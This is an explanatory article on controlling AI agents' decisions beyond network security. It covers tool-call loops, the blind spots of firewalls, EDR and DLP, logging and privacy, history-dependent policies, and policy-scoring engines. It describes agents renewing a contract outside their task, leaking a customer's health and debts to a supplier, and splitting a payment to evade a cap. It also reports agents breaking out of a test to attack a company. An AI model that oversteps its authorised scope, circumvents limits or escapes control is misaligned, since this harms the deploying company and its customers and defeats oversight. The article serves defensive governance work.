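# Controls for monitoring and governing AI agent decisions beyond network security

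## What is an agent's decision, and what does governing it involve?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. Companies let agents pay invoices, change records and contact customers. The agents use valid credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let software into a system) and tools that the company has approved. Governing agents means making sure they do what the company wants. This differs from keeping intruders out, which is the purpose of most security software, because an agent can pay the wrong bill without breaking into anything.

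A company that runs agents needs to know what its existing security tools miss, what can fill the gap, and who is responsible when an agent acts wrongly. The answers depend on what an agent does at each step, which is simpler than the word "agent" suggests.

### How an agent works

In the classical sense, which *Inference after coding agents* (2026) takes from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, an agent is anything that can perceive its environment and intervene in it, which includes a thermostat. Current usage is narrower and mostly reserves the word for systems that let a language model choose which actions to take and in what order. If a programmer fixes the sequence of model calls in advance, the system is usually called a "workflow". The difference matters for control because anyone can read a workflow before it runs and see the order of its steps, whereas an agent's steps are ordered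 only as it runs.

A loop produces that order. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on how agents carry out packaged instructions, describes a loop in which the model receives a task, reasons about what to do, issues a tool call, observes the result and reasons again, until the task is done. A tool call is a structured request to another system, such as a database query, a payment or an email. It consists of the tool's name and the arguments the tool needs. The developer describes each tool to the model beforehand. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes an example of a tool that issues refunds for lost orders.

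The model emits a request for a tool call, and the harness runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The harness is the program that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment.

Suppose an agent's task is to process one invoice. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, the invoice, and descriptions of three tools, which look up purchase orders, look up vendors and make payments. The model returns a call to the purchase-order tool, with the invoice's order number as the argument. The harness runs the lookup, then sends the model a new request containing everything so far plus the result. The model may then call the vendor lookup or the payment tool, or return a message that the amounts differ. A single response can contain several calls,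 unless the developer switches this off. The loop stops when a response contains no tool call, usually because the work is finished and sometimes because the model has reached a length limit or refused. The full sequence of steps on one task is a run, and the record of its messages, calls and results is a trace.

Each result shapes the agent's next choice, as does everything else the harness supplies. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats an agent as a model plus a harness. The model proposes next steps, while the harness determines what the model sees, what it can do, what carries over between steps and how the system catches errors. The harness also controls how much of the history fits into the context window, the limited text a model can take in at once. If the harness has dropped the purchase order or never fetched the vendor's email announcing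 a new price, the model chooses without that information, which probably explains some of what looks like poor judgement.

A developer can also limit what the model decides. OpenAI's guide explains how to restrict the model to a subset of its tools or force it to use a particular one, and it advises against asking the model for arguments that the application already has. If an earlier step has identified the order, for example, ordinary code should pass the order number to the refund tool, and the model should only decide whether to request a refund. This prevents the agent from choosing the wrong order, but the agent can still issue a refund that is not due.

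This arrangement is useful for control because a company can put a check between the request and its execution. This isn't always possible. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the customer's software receives a record of it. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool-use traffic goes to tools that customers define and run themselves, which would normally include a company's payment system.

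### The decision and the action

The payment system receives a call containing a vendor, an amount, and perhaps an invoice number. This call is the agent's action. The decision is the choice of this action for this task, and the call contains very little of the information needed to judge that choice. Whether it was right to pay a vendor 900 euros depends on what someone had asked the agent to do, whether the invoice matches an order, whether a colleague paid the same bill last week, and who may commit the company's money.

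Two calls can match in every field even though one is right and the other is wrong. A payment of 900 euros to a software vendor might settle an invoice that the finance department has approved, or it might buy another year of a service that the company meant to drop. A system that has only the call cannot tell which. Checking the call's form does not help either. OpenAI's "strict mode" makes calls follow the form the developer has declared, with no required fields missing and no unexpected ones added, but a wrong payment can meet those requirements as easily as a right one.

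Whether an agent's decision was right depends on the task, the facts of the case and the company's own rules, all of which lie outside the model. It is useful for a trace to include any reasoning the model wrote before the call, but that reasoning does not show that the decision was right, because an agent can give a sensible reason for a payment that nobody authorised.

### The subscription renewal

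OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes a hypothetical case in which this happens without an attacker or a malfunction in the usual sense. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and it tries to renew the subscription so that invoice processing can continue. The company may well permit both the vendor and the amount, but the renewal falls outside the agent's task because signing a contract has legal consequences and nobody authorised a new one.

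OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would do the same work. The employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and vendor record, notices anything unusual, and decides whether to proceed or ask. The employee recognises the renewal as a new commitment and escalates it. Conventional software applies fixed validation and payment rules, and stops at the renewal because its rules do not cover it. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools, and adapts when information is missing. It may infer that the renewal supports the task and try to pay.

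The conventional software avoids the renewal because it stops at anything it wasn't programmed to handle. It contains nothing about contracts or legal commitments and would stop just as firmly at a harmless oddity, which is a large part of why companies want agents. An agent's ability to fill in gaps makes it useful on a messy invoice, but also leads to the renewal. OpenAI's version of the employee is perhaps a little idealised, since plenty of people in accounts departments must have clicked "renew" without the authority to do so. But the company does have an approval policy tied to roles, and can expect the employee to know it. For the agent, OpenAI proposes authority that extends only as far as the task and an independent approval step, so that routine invoices go through and a new commitment waits for approval.

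Business logic is the set of rules for what an organisation wants done in a given case, such as when a refund is due, which invoices need a matching purchase order, and who may sign a contract. Task scope is what the organisation authorised the agent to do on a particular task, and it is usually narrower than what the agent's credentials allow. OpenAI makes this distinction between scope and credentials when it writes, "A runtime credential is not task authority".

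An agent's action can fit the business logic but fall outside the scope of its task, or stay within scope but break a business rule. For example, an agent assigned to process invoices might renew the company's document-signing service. The company might want to keep the service, and a manager with the authority to renew it might do so the same day, but the renewal would still be outside the agent's task. An agent that pays the same invoice twice has stayed within its task but broken a standard finance rule. A control that checks only scope would miss the double payment, and one that checks only payment rules could allow the renewal.

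Some mistakes of this sort deserve more effort than others. Consequential actions are those that are costly, regulated or hard to reverse, and OpenAI includes changes to live systems, the movement of sensitive data, and material financial or external actions. Reading data can also be consequential. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply before it is sent can stop a bad message, but cannot undo the agent's reading of the sensitive file or close other routes by which its contents might leave.

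### Preventing, detecting and answering for an action

Most companies already have several controls that touch an agent's work.

- A firewall allows or blocks network traffic by address, application or content. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a glossary of security terms, and NIST's *firewall* entry includes the description of a gateway that limits access between networks according to a local security policy.
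- Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that records, and can stop, processes, file operations and connections on a computer. A US government body that sets requirements for security products, the National Information Assurance Partnership, specifies in NIAP's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)* (2026) that such software must collect logins, new processes and the names of new files, and must be able to end a process or quarantine a machine or file.
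- Data-loss prevention (DLP) looks for sensitive data, such as card numbers or health records, as it leaves an approved place, and can block the transfer. The version that Microsoft sells can also just warn the user, or let the user override the block and give a justification.
- Access control consists of rules that say which identity may use which system or action. One definition in NIST's *access control* entry is "The decision to permit or deny a subject access to system objects", which is a decision about access and leaves open what the subject ought to do once inside.

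Preventing an action means keeping it from taking effect, while detecting it means finding out about it, either as it happens or afterwards. One product often does both, as when a DLP policy blocks one kind of transfer and only records another. The difference is large for consequential actions, because detection helps only to the extent that someone can still stop or repair the damage. Stopping an agent can be complicated. OpenAI warns that ending an agent's task may not invalidate a token that another service already holds, while revoking a credential does not halt work already under way.

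Newer controls examine the agent's choices more directly. A policy engine is software outside the agent that checks each proposed action against written rules, such as a payment limit, before the action executes. A reviewing model is a second model that judges an agent's plan, action or run. According to OpenAI, a policy can enforce a threshold, while a reviewing model can point out ambiguity and recommend that a person look at the case. OpenAI says the model's advice should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

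Technical controls can handle prevention and detection, but responsibility for an action has to be assigned to a person. The term "authorization" blurs this distinction. NIST's glossary lists it as a synonym for access control, and the definitions it collects range from granting access privileges to a program to a senior official's explicit acceptance of the risk of running a system. A company can easily have extensive access controls without any manager having accepted responsibility for the consequences.

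The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to use, and the provider is the one that supplies the model or the agent. OpenAI's guide says that the deployer remains responsible for the outcome, even though some of the technical duties may shift to the provider. OpenAI is itself a provider, so this position is in its interest. Holding the company responsible does not identify whom to contact within it. The process owner is the business manager responsible for the process in which the agent works, which for invoices might be the head of accounts payable. The process owner is likely to know that a renewal counts as a new contract, and Microsoft already advises security staff who write DLP policies to ask business process owners which behaviour to allow. The risk owner is the named person who accepts the risk of the agent and answers for its results. The process owner and the risk owner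 may be the same person, but a company may not have named either.

Keeping records of what an agent did does not make anyone answerable for it, although whoever is answerable will certainly need them. OpenAI, by contrast, describes accountability as preserving evidence, and wants companies to keep enough to establish who authorised a piece of work, which agent acted and what changed. Approving an agent's action does not make an employee the risk owner either. When software holds a payment until an employee clicks "approve", the click is part of a preventive control, and the employee may be a junior clerk with forty more requests in the queue.

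## What can firewalls, endpoint detection and data-loss prevention see of an agent's decision?

Suppose a furniture retailer's agent is handling a late delivery. It reads the customer's record and emails a summary to the supplier delivering the sofa. The record contains the address and order number, which the supplier needs, but also a card number, a dispute over an unpaid bill, and a note that the customer has just had surgery. The summary gives the address and adds that the customer "is behind on payments and just out of hospital, so please carry the sofa upstairs". The agent used a valid login and approved tools, but it broke the retailer's rule that staff must not tell suppliers about customers' health or finances.

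SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), which analyzes who is responsible for agents' actions, describes a similar case in which an agent with legitimate access to Salesforce and email sends customer records to the wrong person. The table below follows the retailer's email through the controls a company is likely to have. It assumes the agent runs on an employee's laptop and sends email through a cloud mail service. Products differ, so the entries describe typical ones.

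| Control | What it receives | A rule it can apply | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall, traffic encrypted | Addresses, port, amount of data, often the server's name | Allow connections to the mail service | Allow |
| Firewall, traffic decrypted | The same, plus the recipient and the text | Block malware and uploads to banned sites | Allow |
| EDR | Process, parent process, user account, files, connections | Stop a process that behaves like malware | No alert |
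| DLP | Text, attachments, recipient, any label | Block card numbers and files marked confidential | Allow |
| Access control | The agent's identity, the system, the operation | Let this identity read records and send email | Permit |
| API gateway | The call, its arguments and its credential | Accept only approved recipients | Allow |

Every control in the table has worked as designed. The earlier steps look even more ordinary. Reading the record is one lookup among thousands, and the summarising happens inside the model, so it appears to the company's systems only as another request to the model provider.

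### Firewalls

Without decryption, the firewall would record connections to the customer database, the model provider and the mail service. It would not record the supplier's address, because the agent sends the message through the retailer's own mail service. A firewall rule about suppliers would therefore not match.

The connection to the model can also be hard to identify. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies how to find agents that employees run without approval. It points out that traffic to the model may pass through a content-delivery network that also serves unrelated sites, or through a reseller with an unfamiliar name. The network record does not identify the program that opened the connection. It also leaves out laptops off the company network and models that run on a laptop.

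Many firewalls can decrypt traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again once the company installs its own certificate on employees' computers. This makes the email readable, along with the traffic to the model provider, which reveals more. Because each request repeats the conversation so far, a single one may contain the standing instructions, the task, the customer's full record and the agent's earlier tool calls. An investigator could learn from it that someone asked the agent to sort out a delivery and never asked it to mention the customer's health. But the firewall's content rules look for things like malware and banned sites, so most of this text is irrelevant to them.

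### Endpoint detection

When an agent runs commands, EDR records each one as a child of the agent's process, and the resulting process tree can show much of what the agent did. But the retailer's agent may not run any commands. If its harness reads the record and sends the email through web requests, everything happens inside one process, and EDR may record only a few connections. An agent that runs in a software vendor's cloud leaves no trace on the laptop.

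Even telling an agent from other software takes some work. Canale and Soulis describe a program's footprint as a pair (β, ι), where β is its behaviour and ι is the identity of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they share β but differ in ι. An agent might call a model over the web and run commands, while its twin does the same with a package index in place of the model. Any detector that depends only on β must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or falsely flags the twin.

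The test ran on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 ordinary workloads, and was repeated five times. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin. The paper's detector, which also checks whether the remote service belongs to a known model provider, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs. Its weakness was the timing of scans. For some providers it depended on a record of recent lookups that Windows keeps for one to five minutes, and only about one scan in three caught an agent that ran intermittently.

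Canale and Soulis acknowledge that this was a small test of simple rules and that a commercial EDR product could use finer signals, such as the rhythm in which a model's response arrives. The test also covered only whether an agent was present. With a perfect detector, the retailer would know that an agent sent the email but not whether the supplier should have received it.

### Data-loss prevention and the paraphrase

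DLP comes closest to the substance of the decision because it examines the message itself, using pattern rules, fingerprints and labels. A pattern rule looks for text in a known format. Card numbers are easy to detect because their last digit is a checksum, which lets software discard most random strings of digits. A fingerprint is a compact code computed from a document or database entry the company wants to protect, and the DLP software compares outgoing text against stored fingerprints. A label is a mark such as "confidential" that a person or program has attached to a file. If the agent had attached the customer's record to the email, any of these methods might have stopped the email.

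None of these checks detects the summary. The agent left out the card number, its sentence about the hospital has almost no wording in common with the record, and new text has no label unless the software that produces it copies one over. The agent reworded the record as part of summarizing it, not to evade the checks.

Researchers who study leaks from language models have found the same problem. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy in these models, notes that paraphrased private content often escapes measures based on shared words. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) compares exact matching with judgements of meaning on 200 samples of model output. Exact matching missed 12 of the 100 samples that leaked something. In at least one of those 12, however, the model had copied a secret string exactly, and the match failed because the scoring required the complete set of secrets. The figure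 is therefore a poor guide to how often paraphrases escape, and exact matching could easily miss a larger share of leaks from an agent whose job is to summarise.

*AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for leaks in multi-agent systems, combines pattern matching with a model that judges whether two passages mean the same thing. In calibration on English text, the judge missed 7.4 per cent of leaks and wrongly flagged fewer than 5 per cent of clean cases. This is a research pipeline, but some commercial DLP products also have classifiers trained to recognise subjects such as health. Such a classifier might well catch "just out of hospital", but it might also stop an email about delivering a bed to a hospital.

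Whether a message discloses something is also separate from whether the recipient is allowed to have it. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) scores the two separately, using detection methods to identify disclosure and a policy for each recipient to determine whether it is allowed. The retailer's customer-care team is allowed to read the same words about the surgery that must be kept from the delivery firm.

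Pattern checks are still useful. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber built to monitor its agents. It includes a pattern check that blocks prompts containing passwords or keys before they reach the agent. The check flagged 212 credentials, of which 206 were real, a precision of 97.2 per cent. Precision does not measure how many credentials the check missed. *ADR* reports that simple checks like this work for fixed patterns but fail when the judgement depends on context or company policy.

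### Access control and API gateways

Access control treats the run as two unrelated requests. The agent may read customer records, and it may send email, so both requests succeed.

An API gateway sits in front of the company's systems and receives each call with its arguments, so it can limit recipients or cap the number of messages. This makes it a better place than a firewall to enforce a business rule, but someone still has to supply the rule. In SC Media's *AI agents have broken the security perimeter*, David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, argues that security teams can often establish that an action occurred, but struggle to find out which information influenced it and whether it fitted the business rules. Arcjet has a commercial interest in this view, but his view matches what happens to the retailer's email.

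### Three gaps

A manager at the retailer who wants to know why the agent sent the email, and how to stop the next one, could find any of three gaps. There may be no record of the reason, or there may be a record that nothing links to the email. Or the whole run may be on record, but no rule states what the agent should have done.

Decrypting traffic can only partly recover the reason for an agent's decision. It reveals the instructions and documents that the harness sent to the model, but only if the traffic crossed the company's network, which it would not if the agent ran in a vendor's cloud. The provider may keep some of the model's reasoning on its own servers. The harness may have dropped an important message before sending the request, and the colleague who set the task may have explained it over the phone. Li and colleagues similarly object that gateways that intercept traffic to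 models and tools miss information about the agent's surroundings, such as the software packages it had available. They suggest adding a field to each tool call for the original prompt and the intent behind the call.

The retailer might have both a trace of the run and an EDR log of the laptop but still be unable to link them. If the same employee had two agents working at 10:04, the timestamps may not show which one sent the email. According to *AgentSight* (2025), existing tools for developers record prompts and tool calls but miss what other processes do as a result, while system monitors record the processes without the intent. *AgentLoupe* (2026) is a research attempt to join the two. It captures decrypted model traffic on the computer itself, gives each exchange an identifier, and passes the identifier on to the processes, files and network connections that follow from it. If the agent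 saved its summary to a file and another program emailed the file, the identifier could connect them. To follow the email beyond the computer, the retailer would need a mail service that also stores the identifier.

Li and colleagues use a simpler method at Uber. Their software reads the local files where coding agents store their history and reconstructs each session, from the user's prompt through the agent's reasoning and tool calls to the result. If a user asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent reads the login keys on the laptop, someone reviewing the session can see both the request and the action.

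Recording an agent's actions does not make up for a missing rule. Security Boulevard's *How Runtime Security Can Turn AI Into an Engine for Innovation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that misreads an instruction and deletes customer records when it only needed to leave them out of a report. The company had agreed that agents should never change customer data, but nobody had turned the agreement into a rule that software could enforce.

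Tests of agent monitoring may not reveal this weakness. Uber's team built a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious, and their detector caught 28 of the 42. When they removed its access to company policies, the detection rate hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that most of the attacks broke obvious security principles, so the detector could recognise them without consulting a policy. If so, a company can learn little from a good benchmark score about whether the detector would catch breaches of its own business rules.

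### The confused deputy

An agent can also use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The classic account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler on a commercial system shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The system's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing data was lost.

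Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to indicate which it was using. The engineers tried adding conditions to the rule for opening a file. When Hardy last wrote the rule down, it needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and each new clause tended to open a security hole or break a legitimate program. He prefers capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry the permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

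Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, and the retailer's case can be adapted to illustrate it. If the supplier, which has no access to customer records, emails to ask for "any background on the customer" and the agent provides it, the agent has used the retailer's authority on the supplier's behalf, even if the supplier means no harm. The database allows the read and the mail service allows the message because the agent has permission for both.

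An agent is probably easier to confuse than a compiler, since any text it reads can influence what it does next. A capability that covered only the delivery fields of this order would have prevented the leak. But if the agent needs the full record and can also write to the supplier, capabilities no longer help, because the agent can include data from the record in its message.

### The case for EDR

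Some security companies dispute that any of this requires new tools. In an interview for TechSpective's *The Agentic Threat Surface Already Has A Defense* (2026), Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the large EDR vendor CrowdStrike, argues that an agent's intent is the wrong thing to control. If an agent decides to contact an untrusted server, he says, "The problem is, do you allow that to occur or not?" In his view, EDR can block an agent's actions before they execute, even though the model's reasoning is opaque.

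Zaitsev also told CSO Online's *Runtime* (2026) that EDR can show who or what was acting, because it can trace a suspicious connection back through a chain of processes to a particular agent application. A firewall, he said, shows only that something on the computer is contacting a model. With EDR, a company could then apply stricter rules to an agent than to a person using the same program.

He is right about a large class of failures. If the retailer's agent had tried to upload the customer's record to a file-sharing site, a firewall or EDR rule that permits only approved destinations would have stopped it, whatever the agent's reason. OpenAI recommends restricting outgoing traffic in this way and setting payment thresholds that the payment system itself enforces. DLP can block a card number, and access control can keep the agent out of the payroll system. Conventional tools also look for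 vulnerability exploits and credential theft. OpenAI's agents did both in July 2026 when they broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, in a sequence of more than 17,000 actions, according to SiliconANGLE.

These tools can stop an action whenever the company is willing to forbid it regardless of the reason, so the claim that they "cannot" govern agents is too strong. But the retailer can't forbid its agent to email suppliers, because that is part of the job, and the conventional records for this email don't contain enough to tell a good summary from a bad one.

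Vendors are adding to those records. According to Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon Update Makes the Endpoint the Hub for AI Security*, CrowdStrike now inspects prompts in desktop applications such as ChatGPT and Claude. SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents* (2026) describes a newer product that links a user's prompt to the tools the agent used and the effects on the system. If it works as described, it would supply both reasons and links on the computers it covers. These are CrowdStrike's claims, and no public independent test of them appears to exist.

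CrowdStrike's competitors have their own products to sell. Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* criticizes endpoint detection in its title, but it also recommends a control on the endpoint. Darley, who co-founded the agent security company Geordie AI, makes the more specific objection in *Rethinking Security* that agents often work through cloud services and APIs, which software on a device can't reach. Anyone can check whether this applies to a particular agent by finding out where it runs.

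CrowdStrike concedes that the hardest case is an agent that drifts from its intended behaviour but "never breaks a rule". The company plans to release software in the last quarter of 2026 that learns each agent's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. This could catch an agent that suddenly emails fifty suppliers. But if the retailer's agent has mentioned customers' health in every delivery email since its first day, the software may treat that as normal.

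Security teams may also have a tool that can block an agent but not use it to do so. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals. When an agent steps outside its job, 11 per cent said they automatically block it, 38 per cent wait for a person to approve the action, and 24 per cent just log it.

### What the logs add

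OpenAI's guide distinguishes three sources of logs. A gateway's log can show which action the agent attempted and with what authority. An endpoint log helps to establish the state of the agent and the computer at the time. The harness's log can often explain the purpose of the action and which credentials the agent used. For the retailer's email, only the harness is likely to have kept the task, the record and the summary together, so its log is the one that could show that nobody had asked for health information. (Whether to believe the reasons a model gives in such a log is another matter.)

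As a minimum, OpenAI recommends that companies collect:

- the person or organisation that started the work, the agent's identity and the task
- the relevant context and policy, with sensitive content minimised or redacted
- the tool action and its destination
- required approvals and enforcement decisions
- the result of the action and its material effect
- correlation with the company's existing security records

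Darley told CSO Online that not every agent platform produces logs. According to the article, coding agents can also overwrite a session's log when someone replays the session. The article recommends copying logs to a separate store that the agent cannot alter. Log volume is also a problem, because an agent can generate 10 to 20 times as many entries as an employee over the same two hours.

Logs also arrive late. Uber's software collects its data once an hour, and credentials had often left the company by the time it raised an alert. Uber therefore added the check that blocks prompts.

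A company with agents from several vendors needs their logs to use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, defines shared names in its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, which it still marks as in development. They cover items such as the messages sent to a model and the tools available to it. According to the database company Greptime (2026), as of May there was no public timetable for a stable version, and names could still change. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, considers the conventions for chat mature and those for agents and tools less settled. Adoption is also uneven. A forum post, *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, complains that Vercel's widely used AI development kit has its own field names, so monitoring tools need an adapter to extract the prompts and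 responses.

### The privacy cost

The OpenTelemetry conventions leave recording of prompt and response text off by default because, according to OpenObserve, that text routinely contains personal data. A company that turns on standard logging with its default settings will probably record that its agent sent an email, but not the text the model had received beforehand.

If the retailer kept the text, its log would hold a second copy of the card number, the payment dispute and the note about surgery, open to technical staff who should not be reading customer records. The log would also contain whatever employees typed to the agent. OpenAI warns that keeping prompts can create privacy obligations, and suggests that companies preserve references and details of each decision instead of the full content. The retailer could store the record's number and version, the fields the agent read, and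 the policy in force. Those details would establish that the agent had read the health note, and the mail service's copy of the email would show that it passed the information on.

Li and colleagues report that Uber keeps prompts and reasoning for 13 months, allows only security staff to access them, and uses automated scanning to redact passwords and other secrets where possible. If the retailer also kept these records and redacted them using pattern rules, the software would remove the card number but leave the sentence about the hospital.

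## How can an agent break a rule when every step is permitted?

Many company rules are meant to control the combined effect of several actions. For example, a company limits payments to control how much it spends without a manager's approval, and limits messages so that no customer gets five in a day. But software usually checks such rules one action at a time. An agent can therefore pass every check and still produce the result the company wanted to prevent.

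Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, which the research firm published in August 2026, proposes tests that companies can run against their own controls. Four of them concern this problem:

- A company caps each payment at $1,000. An agent receives a request to pay $5,000 and makes five transfers of $1,000, each of which passes.
- An agent may look up individual customer records for support purposes. It retrieves 200 of them in separate queries and compiles a customer database, which amounts to a bulk export that no single user may make.
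- A company allows one message per customer per day. Five agents, each responsible for a different product line, contact the same customer on the same day.
- A user asks for the cheapest compliant cloud hosting provider. The agent finds that some migrations are much more complex than others, starts to give weight to speed, and recommends a provider that costs 40 per cent more but deploys faster.

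Forrester constructed these cases, and another in which an agent leaves facts out of a request for approval. They show how controls can fail, but Forrester gives no figures for how often agents behave in these ways.

The checks fail for different reasons. The payment check doesn't account for the earlier transfers. If the agent handles each support question in a separate run, a check on customer lookups might have to track them across many runs. Even then, a count of lookups is a poor guide, because a busy support agent may legitimately open 200 records in a day, and a limit high enough to allow that would also permit a slow export. The limit on messages fails because each agent's check covers only that agent's messages.

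The hosting recommendation is a different sort of failure because it breaks no company rule. The agent may have found something the user would like to know, but it should have asked before changing the criterion. Software could compare the recommendation with the cheapest compliant quote only if someone had kept the original request in a form it can test.

### Splitting a payment

Suppose the $1,000 cap exists because the finance department wants a manager to approve anything larger. The software checks each transfer against the cap separately, so it allows five transfers of $1,000. An agent can split a payment this way without trying to evade the cap. If it first attempts a $5,000 transfer and gets an error message that includes the limit, splitting the payment is an obvious way to finish the job.

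One fix is for the software to keep a running total for each invoice. The first transfer brings the total to $1,000, and the software blocks the second because it would bring the total to $2,000. But by then the company has already paid $1,000 of an invoice that no manager approved. To avoid this, the software could compare the full invoice amount with the cap before allowing any transfer. It would have to look up the invoice, because the call may contain only the transfer amount.

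A running total also blocks some payments the company wants to make and misses others it should block. The table compares three versions of the rule, each with a $1,000 limit.

| Situation | The company wants to | Cap per transfer | Total per invoice | Total per vendor per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $5,000 invoice, five transfers in a day | Stop | Pays all | Stops the second | Stops the second |
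| One $3,000 invoice, three agreed monthly instalments | Pay | Pays all | Stops the second | Pays all |
| One $5,000 purchase, billed as five $1,000 invoices in a month | Stop | Pays all | Pays all | Stops the second |
| Five unrelated $1,000 orders from one vendor in a month | Pay | Pays all | Pays all | Stops the second |

The instalments are fairly easy to fix. A manager can approve the whole invoice in advance, and the software can check for that approval. The split invoice is harder. In the payment system, one purchase billed as five invoices looks the same as five unrelated orders: five invoice numbers, one vendor, $1,000 each. No rule that uses only those fields can stop one and allow the other. The software would need the purchase orders or the contract, and someone may still have to decide whether five orders are really one. (Employees split purchases to stay under approval limits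 too, so this is not peculiar to agents.)

Forrester describes a stricter fix from vendors of process-management software. They attach a key to the invoice number and accept that key only once, however many processes the agent starts. This works even if nobody knows the agent's plan. It would presumably have the same trouble with instalments and split invoices, though, because it also relies on the invoice number to identify what the company is paying for.

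### Rules that take the past into account

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a general form for such rules. They define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including what the company has registered about it, such as its purpose and owner. P is the sequence of steps the agent has taken so far, each with its type, input and output. The agent's proposed next action is s, which has a type and an input but no output yet. Σ is a shared state that records relevant facts about all the company's agents. The function returns the probability that carrying out s would violate the policy.

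The running total fits this form because P contains the earlier transfers and s contains the new one. The policy adds up the transfers for that invoice and returns 1 if the sum exceeds the cap, and 0 otherwise. If the agent could make the transfers in separate runs, the total has to be in Σ instead. The limit of one message per customer per day also needs Σ, because an agent's history doesn't contain the messages that other agents sent.

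Access control is a special case in which the function uses very little of its input. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's permitted list and 1 if it is not:

π(A, P, s, Σ) = 0 if type(s) ∈ Allowed(A), and 1 otherwise

The right-hand side does not include P, Σ or the input to the action. An agent with permission to make transfers therefore gets the same answer for the fifth transfer as for the first. The $1,000 cap also depends on the amount, but it still ignores the past. Kaptein and colleagues do not count written instructions to the agent as policies. An instruction makes a violation less likely, but nothing stops the agent if it proposes the action anyway.

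Software that applies these policies can update a few values at each step instead of rereading the whole run. It can track values such as the number of steps taken, whether anyone has approved the task, and the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has read.

The shared state is harder to maintain. In the engine that the company Kyvvu is developing from this framework, the state can lag slightly behind events. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the engine may miss violations when many agents act at once. If five agents check the record of customer messages in the same second, each could find that nobody has written to the customer that day, and all five would write. To prevent this, the software has to make the agents take turns, which slows them down.

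A company will have many policies, so the engine combines their results into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Each factor is the probability that the action complies with one policy. Their product is supposed to be the probability that it complies with all of them, which makes v the probability that it violates at least one.

Suppose a company has fifty policies, and each returns a violation probability of 0.02 for a proposed action. The combined score is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64. If the company blocks anything above 0.5, the engine will block the action even though every individual score is far below that threshold.

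The figure of 0.64 is correct only if the violations are independent. Otherwise, the same fifty scores allow any probability from 0.02 to 1. The probability is 0.02 if all fifty policies depend on one uncertain fact, such as whether an email address belongs to an outsider, because the action will then violate all of them or none. It is 1 if the action could violate any one of the policies but never two at once, because the fifty probabilities then add up. Policies in a real company probably overlap a good deal, so 0.64 is probably too high.

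Kaptein and colleagues write that the score "does not grow artificially" with the number of policies, but they later concede, in a list of open problems, that adding policies raises it and could block actions that no single policy would block. This problem doesn't arise when every policy returns either 0 or 1, because the combined score is then 1 whenever any policy forbids the action. They expect most policies to work this way.

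Kaptein and colleagues give an example of a graded policy for agents that send data outside the company. It divides the sensitivity level of the most sensitive data the agent has read by the top of the scale. If that level is 3 on a five-point scale, the agent scores 0.6 for sending anything out, even harmless information such as directions to the car park. Treating this score as a probability would require comparing it with actual violations, and they say the labelled records for such a comparison do not yet exist at the necessary scale. Kyvvu's engine treats its scores as indicators of severity.

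The paper contains no experiments, so it offers no evidence that an engine of this kind would catch many violations in practice or allow enough of the agents' useful work to continue. All three authors list Kyvvu as an affiliation. Neither the affiliation nor the lack of experiments affects the point about access control, which anyone can verify by looking at which inputs the rule uses.

### The Chinese Wall

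Finance had rules that depend on history long before AI agents existed. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalises one for market analysts, who must not advise a company if they have inside knowledge of its competitor.

All the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. An analyst may open a file if they have already read from its dataset or have read nothing in its class. A new analyst can start anywhere. Once they have read about Oil Company A, they may read about Bank A but not about Oil Company B. Neither oil company's files are off limits in themselves, since an analyst who started with Oil Company B would be barred from Oil Company A instead.

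The computer applies the rule by keeping a table of who has read what. Brewer and Nash show why a fixed list of permissions cannot replace this table. Suppose an analyst falls ill and the manager wants a colleague to take over. The list shows which files the colleague may open, but not which ones they have opened, so the manager cannot tell whether the change would give the colleague inside knowledge of two competitors.

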